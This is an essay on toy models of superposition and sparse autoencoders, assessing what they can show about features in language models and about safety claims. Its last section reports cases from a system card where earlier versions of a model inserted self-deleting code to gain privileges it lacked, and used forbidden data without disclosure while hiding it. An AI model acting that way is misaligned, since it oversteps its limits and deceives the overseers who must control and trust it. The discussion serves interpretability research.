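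Philosophers of science face the same problem with their own toy models. An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules, used to show how the group behaves. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, the philosopher Dunja Šešelja asks what we can learn from such models of scientific communities, most of which are highly idealised.

One of her examples is a model by Kevin Zollman in which each simulated scientist chooses between two hypotheses, much as a gambler chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. In every round, the scientists test the hypothesis they think is better, share the results with connected colleagues, and update their beliefs. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections settled on the better hypothesis more often. In a fully connected community, a misleading early result reached everyone at once,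 and they could all abandon the better hypothesis too soon.

Other researchers checked how much this result depends on the model's settings. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner changed the hypotheses' chances of success slightly and found that all the networks did equally well. Frey and Šešelja made the scientists in the model slower to give up a hypothesis, and the result changed again. Philosophers call the first check sensitivity analysis, because it varies the model's parameters, and the second derivational robustness analysis, because it varies the simplifying assumptions.

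Šešelja concludes that Zollman's model does not support advice to real scientists. She puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that such a model represents something real, and rejects treating it as valid until someone proves otherwise. But she thinks the model is valuable even if no one improves it, because it proves that sensible individual choices can lead a group to a bad outcome, whether or not the conditions for this ever occur. A model can fail even at this modest task if its result is trivial, because there is no reason to run a simulation when everyone could have worked out the result from what they already knew about the process.

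In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) describes the explanations such models give as "epistemically opaque", meaning that they offer a possible cause but leave unclear the conditions under which it would operate. Robustness checks and comparisons with data can make the explanations less opaque. She also reports two views more favourable to simple models. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that a modeller who only wants to show that something is possible may not need such checks and can instead argue that the model is plausible. Aydinonat and colleagues recommend judging a model together with the later models built on it, because its contribution may be hard to see in isolation.

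The toy superposition networks have mixed but respectable results on these tests. The basic demonstration was not trivial, since experience with linear models suggested that it might fail. It has also proved robust, because networks with other activation functions and other tasks store features in superposition too, but the sharpness of the transitions has not proved robust. The toy work remained opaque, in Šešelja's sense, as an explanation of polysemantic neurons in language models because nobody knew whether real features met its conditions, though researchers soon built a tool that seemed able to test this.

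### The sparse autoencoder programme

The tool was the sparse autoencoder, and work on it became the largest research programme that the toy networks encouraged. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from some layer of a network, expands it into a much longer list z, and uses the list to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Vz + v

E and V are tables of weights, and e and v are biases. Each position in z is called a latent, and each column of V is the direction belonging to that latent. Training reduces the average of

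‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The other term, weighted by λ, penalises active latents, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with only a few of its directions. If the network stores sparse features in superposition, the columns of V should end up pointing along the features.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this on synthetic data in December 2022, three months after the toy paper. They chose random directions as the true features, made a few of them active at a time, and trained autoencoders on the sums. For each true feature, they then found the latent with the most similar direction. The autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly when it had enough latents and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics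 Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Huben and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to small transformers and found latents that responded to inputs such as DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, others scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among the most capable models, and released autoencoders for open models. Judged by their fruitfulness, the toy networks looked very successful, although they were only partly responsible for this work. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding to explain cells in the visual cortex in 1996, and Yun and colleagues had applied a related method to transformers in 2021.

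### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of quality could distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and in another they used the models before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same token never produced the same input twice.

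They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a short description of what activated each latent. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. If its judgments were accurate, the description fit and the latent counted as interpretable.

In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. The control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, latents from the trained networks still scored better, consistent with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

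Heap and colleagues suggest that the random networks may simply pass on structure that is already in the text. Most words are rare, so the input is sparse before the network does anything to it. If x = Fa, where the columns of F are feature directions and most entries of a are zero, then multiplying by any table of random weights R gives

Rx = (RF)a

Since a is unchanged, the output is a sum of the same sparse features in new directions. Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser than they were, and Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more. Either way, an interpretable latent could reflect the statistics of English rather than something the model has learned.

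Heap and colleagues could separate the two kinds of network with a simple extra measurement, the number of different tokens that activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. The autoencoders had therefore captured a difference that the standard scores did not reflect.

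### Missing features and frozen weights

In 2025, Leask and colleagues argued that autoencoders do not find a network's canonical units of analysis, and Paulo and Belrose argued that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This matters for the toy work because a toy network has one correct list of features, which the experimenter wrote. If two autoencoders give different lists for the same language model, at most one can be correct, and there may be no single correct list.

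Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cite several studies from 2025 in which autoencoders generalised poorly to new tasks or did worse than hoped in applications. To find out why autoencoders with good scores had performed poorly in use, they returned to synthetic data.

Earlier tests of this kind used about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is closer to the ratio of latents to dimensions in practice. Their data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They configured each autoencoder with the true number of features and the average number active at a time. They tested four designs and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average.

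When all features were equally common, three of the four designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the 3,200 features. One came close to only 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. Explained variance was about 0.71, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other designs found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

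This test was demanding because the compressed-sensing expression k log(n/k) comes to about 102 for 20 active features out of 3,200, which is roughly the number of dimensions available. Even someone who knew every direction might struggle to tell which features were active. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, which shows that the directions could be found, and the three failures show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they were.

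Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on real activations, whose true features are unknown. Their main experiments used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. One restricted version had random, frozen directions and could learn only when to use them. Another had frozen encoder weights, so it could learn directions and thresholds but not what each latent responded to. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

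The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as the ordinary one. At a typical setting, its explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85, and its interpretability score was 0.88 against 0.90. It did at least as well as the ordinary version on a test of causal editing, in which researchers change latents so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

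Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the standard measures cannot show that features are real. But the soft freeze still leaves plenty of room for learning. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point. That is large in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

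The fully frozen versions are a fairer comparison, and most measures distinguished them from ordinary autoencoders. Their explained variance fell to about 0.6, and their causal editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The exception was sparse probing, which picks the single latent that best indicates something like the topic of a news story. Random directions scored 0.70, the same as learned ones, and random encoder weights scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of latents, one will often fit the topic by chance.

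### Why wide use is weak evidence

These results make it harder to count the autoencoder programme as a success for the toy networks. The superposition hypothesis is built into any autoencoder with more latents than dimensions, because the autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of a few directions from an overcomplete list. Training one with 64 latents on two-dimensional random noise may produce as many as 64 directions, although the noise contains no features. Many of the hundreds of papers that report features in superposition therefore assumed the hypothesis rather than confirming it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, introduces autoencoders by way of superposition.

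The reasoning is not completely circular, however. Autoencoders reconstructed activations badly in Heap and colleagues' noise control, so they can do poorly when the structure they assume is missing. They can also produce results that their users did not expect. Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and sometimes more than half, which fits badly with the assumption that features are sparse. Researchers had wondered whether these latents were artefacts of training, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that they reflect real features, including some that track a token's position in the text.

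Defenders of autoencoders can also reply that these criticisms do not discredit the whole approach, and the critics largely agree. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how autoencoders are evaluated, not the whole approach, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. An autoencoder that clearly beat the handicapped versions would give better evidence that it had found something. In chess, the comparison with random weights already favours autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues found that they recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the input, so a random network has less existing structure to pass on.

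The reply is reasonable, but it defends the possibility that autoencoders work rather than the evidence that they do. The toy networks' most secure contribution is to method. Korznikov and colleagues discovered the missing features by constructing an artificial setting in which they knew every feature, as Elhage and colleagues had done. The toy work thus helped inspire sparse autoencoders and supplied a way to detect their mistakes. This counts as fruitfulness in Gelfert's sense even if researchers eventually stop using sparse autoencoders.

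### Does a toy result have to transfer?

In 2026, researchers were still arguing about whether a result on a small network matters if nobody has shown it in a large one. That February, the AI researcher Ziming Liu described a common complaint in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, or may work for entirely different reasons. Some defenders of small models answer that a young science has to begin with systems simple enough to understand, and that a result about a small network is valuable in itself.

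Liu's more demanding answer is that researchers should move from the toy to the real case in small steps, changing one thing at a time, and study the point where the behaviour changes. An AI study has a network and data, either of which can be simple or complex, and he counts the study as a toy unless both are complex. In one project he supervised, a student used a tiny network and two-dimensional data to try to reproduce a puzzling behaviour of an image generator. The behaviour appeared, but nobody could tell whether it had the same cause as in the generator. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting the data to ten images.

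The autoencoder studies show how useful such steps can be. A transformer with random weights that reads real text is an intermediate step between a toy network and a trained language model, and it showed that sparse structure can come from the text. Increasing the number of features per dimension from two to 32, and making their frequencies very unequal instead of equal, revealed failures that had not appeared with simpler data.

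Liu's method has a limit in this case. Researchers can gradually make invented data more realistic, but at some point they have to replace the invented features with a language model's real ones, and then they no longer have a list of correct answers. They can't make that change gradually. They can still compare things they can measure in both toy and language models, such as loss or the effect of an attack, but these are indirect signs of how a model stores features.

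Whether a toy result has to transfer to larger networks depends on what someone claims for it. The demonstration of superposition in small networks does not have to transfer, because it is a finding about those networks. A claim about how language models store features has to be tested on language models, and Šešelja is right to put the burden on the person who makes it. A concept has to be useful in studying larger networks, but it need not yield true predictions about them. For example, the concept of a privileged basis proved useful in studying transformers when an expectation based on it failed.

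### Scoring the three concepts

The three concepts do not do equally well on these standards, and the toy networks do not deserve equal credit for them:

| Concept | Is it exact? | Does it survive changed assumptions? | Is it fruitful outside toy networks? | How much is due to the toy networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged basis | Yes | Yes, after revision to include training | Yes, in transformers | Very little |
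| Interference | Yes | Mostly | Yes, mainly in image classifiers | Part |
| Feature phase change | Partly | The three outcomes do, the abruptness often does not | Hardly, so far | Most |

The last two columns show that the toy networks contributed least to the concept that has been most useful in real transformers, and most to the one that has hardly been used outside toy models. This is awkward for the exploratory reading, according to which the toy networks supplied concepts for studying larger systems.

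Three concepts are too few to establish a pattern, and the apparent pattern may only reflect which concepts are easier to test. Researchers can look for special axes in a transformer without knowing any of its features, and the output classes of an image classifier give them known directions for testing interference. To test for a feature phase change, they would have to identify the same feature in several models. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to make this possible, but in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, most designs missed nearly all the rare features, which should be the ones in superposition according to the phase diagram.

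## What can exploratory success not establish about frontier systems?

The toy superposition networks showed that a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions. This success cannot establish how a frontier system stores its features, or whether researchers have found them all. Only measurements on a particular language model can show whether it uses superposition and how much of its behaviour superposition explains.

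### Five claims in two words

"Superposition exists" can mean at least five things:

1. Some neural network can store more features than it has dimensions.
2. A particular large model does so.
3. Superposition is the main reason why that model's neurons respond to unrelated things.
4. The model arranges its features as the toy networks did, in opposite pairs, pentagons and similar shapes.
5. Researchers can list all of the model's features.

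The toy networks are enough to establish the first claim, because one example proves that something is possible. The other four claims need evidence from the large model itself.

To show that a large model uses superposition, researchers would have to identify more features than the model has dimensions and recover their values from its activations. Shi and colleagues use a definition of this kind, which requires the features' directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover each feature to within a stated error. A long list of directions learned by a sparse autoencoder is not enough, because researchers choose the length of the list when they set up the autoencoder. To show that superposition is the main cause of polysemantic neurons, they would have to measure the other causes too. To support the claim about shapes, they would have to measure the angles between the directions of known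 features, and to show that a list of features is complete, they would need some way to tell that none are missing.

These claims are also fairly independent. A model could store extra features in clusters instead of pentagons, and most of its polysemantic neurons could have a cause other than superposition. A model with fewer features than dimensions might have no superposition, and its features might still be easy to list completely.

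The concept's usefulness does not support any of the last four claims, because researchers would need the concept just as much if a test for superposition came out negative. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that grades interpretability findings, rates superposition as validated in toy networks but only between "proposed" and "causally suggestive" in real ones. It also criticizes later papers on autoencoders for sometimes treating superposition in real models as established.

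### Evidence from individual neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues studied the Pythia language models with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's activations. They limited each probe to a few neurons. If a probe works with only one neuron, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that property.

Shi and colleagues reported that the middle layers contained neurons that detect properties like French text. Removing one of them raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect a property very well and still have little effect on the model's loss.

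The early layers looked more like superposition. Some neurons distinguished a compound word from other phrases that shared one of its parts, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other combinations, although each neuron was ambiguous by itself. This resembles an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in their network with ten features and five neurons. At the highest sparsity, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

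Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that a layer held more features than neurons, and the compound word might itself be a combination of finer features. A probe can also find a property that the model never uses. A compound word is a logical AND of its parts, and Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that suitable one-layer networks with random weights make every pairwise AND of their inputs readable. However, their proof relies on reading many neurons at once, so it does not account for a detector made of three neurons.

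Attempts to measure superposition in real networks have given conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis took better autoencoder reconstructions as a sign that adversarial training reduces superposition. Shi and colleagues contrast this with work by Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's latents. That estimate can rise as a network becomes more robust. The two measures may track different things, and neither is a count of features that researchers have independently identified.

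### Loss and width

As developers make language models larger, the models' loss falls along a smooth curve known as a power law. In the most ambitious attempt to apply the toy networks to language models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposed that superposition is an important reason for this.

They kept the toy network's design but made some features more common than others. In many runs, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means a steeper drop from common to rare features. They also adjusted the training algorithm either to shrink the feature directions or to push their lengths towards one, which let them control how many features a network stored without changing the data.

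If a network stores only the most common features, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition, its errors come from the features it drops:

L ≈ (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over the dropped features

Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature i. Active values lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and 4/3 is their average square. How fast this loss falls as the network's width m grows depends on the frequencies. With α = 1.2, it falls roughly as 1/m^0.2, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

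In strong superposition, the network stores every feature and its errors come from interference. When many directions are spread out in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. The loss therefore also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. In the experiments, this held for many frequency distributions, as long as α was no more than about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. For its direction, they used the token's row in the language-model head, the final table of weights, which gives every token a score as a candidate for the next one. The squared overlaps between rows shrank roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss with

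L = C/mᵃ + constant

The constant covers whatever does not depend on model size, including the unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The toy network could have failed this test. Token frequencies have an α of about 1, so if a model with 50,000 tokens stored only the most common ones, doubling its width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the part of the loss above the constant by about 18%. Strong superposition predicts a 50% reduction, and the fitted exponent gives 47%.

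But other explanations could produce similar numbers. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps in the language-model head are not evidence that training arranged its rows in any special way. The language models also get deeper as they get wider, and the fitted exponent combines both effects. Liu and colleagues argue that the part of the loss due to depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they do not know exactly how it depends on depth. They also mention an earlier toy model in which the loss falls as 1/m because noise averages out, though they think this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

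Superposition is also least surprising in the language-model head, because a model that has to predict any of 50,000 tokens from a few thousand dimensions can hardly avoid overlapping rows. As Shi and colleagues point out, the study did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers would look for a feature such as deception.

### Has the toy network become a representation?

For the language-model head, the toy network is now a representational model in the ordinary sense. In Liu and colleagues' work, each feature stands for a token, the number of features for the vocabulary size, and the hidden dimension for the language model's width. They also measured how frequent the features are, which nobody had yet done for a real network in 2022, and compared a predicted number with the data.

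Elhage and colleagues, however, wanted to understand features that a network discovers for itself. Tokens are not such features, because the designers of a language model list them before training begins. The study of tokens avoids the problem of identifying features by using the one part of the model where someone has already listed them.

The evidence is also weaker than what revived Turing's model. Biologists saw the stripes of living fish rearrange themselves in a way the rival model could not explain. Liu and colleagues compared finished language models without changing how much superposition they used. A stronger test would be to train language models of the same width with different amounts of superposition and check whether those with more have a lower loss, as in the toy networks. Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps vectors at length one and trains faster,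 as a promising sign. But nGPT constrains the hidden states as well as the weights, so it may train faster for reasons other than superposition.

A successful experiment of this kind would show that the toy network is a good model of how loss depends on width. We would still not know which features a language model has or whether anyone can find them all.

### Why neurons respond to several things

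Researchers knew in 2022 that superposition might explain only some polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes it as a possible cause of some of them, and Scherlis and colleagues noted that there are other causes. One is that features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with individual neurons.

Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. Training starts from random weights, so two features can happen to start out closest to the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that regularisation (a pressure towards small or sparse values) and noise during training can then keep them together. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) emphasises that this can happen even when there are more neurons than features. For example, if each of 100 features starts out closest to one of 1,000 neurons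 at random, about five pairs of features will share a neuron.

These explanations have different practical consequences. If features share neurons by accident, the network could give each feature its own neuron without losing anything, but if it has too few neurons for its features, separating some features would mean dropping others or making the network larger.

It is hard to tell superposition from accidental sharing by looking at which features share a neuron. Olah and colleagues' example of cars and dogs fits superposition because the two rarely appear together. But if features are sparse, almost any two rarely appear together, so features that shared a neuron by accident would usually look the same.

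Kong and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, came closest to a direct test. They split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, especially when many features had shared each neuron, which suggests that sharing reduces accuracy. But splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, and the study did not establish why the features had shared neurons.

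Some neurons may also look more meaningful than they are. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in the most strongly activating texts about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. If a researcher reads two such patterns into one neuron, the neuron will appear to have two meanings. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. The claim that superposition is the main cause is still a working hypothesis, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* treats it as one.

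### Correlated and curved features

A different problem with the toy geometry is that features in real text are not independent. "December" and "Christmas", for example, often occur in the same passage. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) showed that networks can use such correlations to make interference useful.

As an extreme case, suppose two features always have the same value f, and a network stores both in one dimension with weights of 1/√2. The readout for each feature is f/2 from itself plus f/2 from the other, which is exactly f. Half of each correct answer would be interference in the 2022 paper's terms, and the network does not need a ReLU to remove it.

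In a small experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave a network 12 features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network also arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed the opposite pairs seen in the 2022 work, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. The opposite pairs were therefore only one of several arrangements, and whether they formed depended on the number of dimensions.

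Prieto and colleagues then trained the 2022 network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, so the features were known but their correlations were realistic. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened in wider networks but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the names of the months formed a circle.

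Other researchers had already found such clusters and circles in language models, and the standard toy picture did not explain them. Prieto and colleagues offer a potential explanation, but their network is still a toy, so they have not shown that the explanation holds for language models. Their results do give a reason not to expect pentagons in a language model, and they show that the 2022 geometry depends on assumptions that text does not satisfy.

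A measure that works well on independent features can also give wrong results when features are correlated. Liu and colleagues count a feature as stored if its direction is longer than 1/2, and by this measure weight decay reduces superposition. In the arrangement that Prieto and colleagues expect weight decay to encourage, the squared lengths of all the directions add up to about the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the squared lengths average 0.1, which corresponds to a length of about 0.32. Liu and colleagues' measure would therefore count a typical word as not stored, even though the network stores it with the help of related words.

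Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) found days, months and years arranged in circles within two-dimensional planes of a language model's activations. When the researchers replaced the activations in those planes, the model's answers changed on two tasks, so the model evidently used the planes. It is less certain whether a circle is one two-dimensional feature or 12 correlated features squeezed together, as in the toy network.

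This uncertainty affects any attempt to count or list features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that, in a task that involved counting, a model represented the count along a curve, which an autoencoder split into separate directions. This produced several entries for what may have been a single quantity, so treating every entry as a feature would overestimate how many the model had.

### From a list of features to a safety claim

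Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let researchers show that a model will not do something, such as deliberately deceive people. Such a claim covers every feature in the model and every situation in which people might use it, so it needs much stronger evidence than a claim that some feature is present.

The toy networks and the concepts researchers developed with them do not provide evidence that a frontier model lacks a particular feature. That would require a search thorough enough to have found the feature if it were there. The concept of superposition gives researchers an idea of what a hidden feature might look like, and a reason to worry that they have missed some.

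A search that finds nothing may be very weak evidence that a feature is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a feature for deception. The best autoencoder in Korznikov and colleagues' test with unequal frequencies found 43% of the features. At that success rate, a search that finds no deception feature lowers the auditor's estimate to 36%. If the method finds only 10% of rare features, the estimate falls only to 47%. Deception may well be rare in the data researchers use to train an autoencoder, especially if a model deceives people only when it has something to gain.

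Even a complete list of the features in one layer would not be enough to rule out deception. A model might deceive someone by combining features that look harmless separately, such as those representing what is true and what the listener believes. It might also compute the relevant feature in a later layer. Researchers would also have to know how the model uses the features.

A safety case may not need a complete list of features. Researchers can replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check whether the model still behaves the same way. If it does, the missing features made no difference to the behaviour they tested. This is a better approach because it measures the effect of the missing features. But it covers only the inputs in the test, and a deceptive model might behave differently on others. Shi and colleagues also separate the claim that a substitute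 preserves a model's behaviour from the stronger claim that it explains how the model produces that behaviour. To support the stronger claim, researchers have to predict the results of new interventions.

If researchers find a direction that reliably activates when a model hides something, they can use it as a warning sign. It can be useful even if it misses some cases, but the model may still be hiding something when the direction is inactive.

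### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers already use feature directions in this way on frontier models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described sparse autoencoder features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, it used them to support the more specific claim that earlier versions of the model sometimes recognised they were breaking a rule and then covered it up.

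In one case, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to insert code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file, and it designed the code to remove itself afterwards. Anthropic reports that autoencoder features for strategic manipulation activated while the model ran the clean-up commands, and that a feature for concealed or deceptive actions activated when it wrote the line that triggered the exploit. Anthropic says it did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

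Some steps in this argument depend much more on the toy picture than others:

| Step | Did Anthropic measure it? | Does it depend on the toy picture? |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote code that removed traces of what it had done | Yes, the transcript contains the code | No |
| Its activations are sums of a few features from a long list | It measured which learned directions were active, but not whether they are the model's own features | Yes |
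| The active directions represent manipulation and concealment | Partly, from the texts that activate them and their effects on the output | Partly, because it assumes that each direction has a single meaning |
| Changing such a direction changes behaviour | Yes, for a related feature | No |
| No worrying direction was active, so the model meant no harm | Only for directions on the list | Yes, and it also assumes that the list is complete enough |

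The hardest step to assess is the inference from an active direction to its meaning. The model was writing an exploit that it had described as "sneaky", so a direction for concealment might represent the subject of the text rather than any recognition of wrongdoing. A reader could have recognised the concealment from the transcript alone. The autoencoder would contribute more if its directions revealed something that the text did not.

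Steering experiments provide stronger evidence because they change the model's activations and measure the result. In one test, a model was likely to search for login credentials it was not supposed to use. When Anthropic reduced the activity of a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Moderately increasing the feature's activity also made the model search less, because it refused more often. In other settings, a moderate increase made misaligned actions more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

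Anthropic suggests that the direction represents both a forbidden action and disapproval of it. It supports this by reporting that the ten most similar emotion directions were all negative and intense. But the top three had a similarity of only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's direction (0.13 squared). The behavioural effects are facts about the model whether or not its features are in superposition. But the suggestion that one direction has two roles is hard to reconcile with a list in which every entry stands for one thing.

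The final step in the table comes from a second case, in which the model had been told not to read certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer to its task appeared in the results. The model used the answer without disclosing this, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic says no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the search was an accident.

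This may be right, but it is a small version of the argument from a complete list, and it works only if the autoencoder would have detected a bad intention. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. An intention that the model represented elsewhere, or along a direction the autoencoder had missed, could have gone unnoticed.

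Anthropic's attempts to detect whether the model recognised that it was being tested show how much results can depend on the method. One method computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on similar prompts that described a test. This method does not assume superposition, because a model with fewer features than dimensions could also have such a direction. The other method used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic found that the direction was noisy and correlated only weakly with the descriptions, though it had more confidence in cases that both methods flagged.

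The features did not explain all of the model's behaviour either. Anthropic tried to find out why post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's conduct, had made some unwanted actions more common. It found that the effects of features often changed during post-training, which made it hard to compare a feature's activity at two times. In some cases, Anthropic learned more by searching the training data for key phrases and commands.
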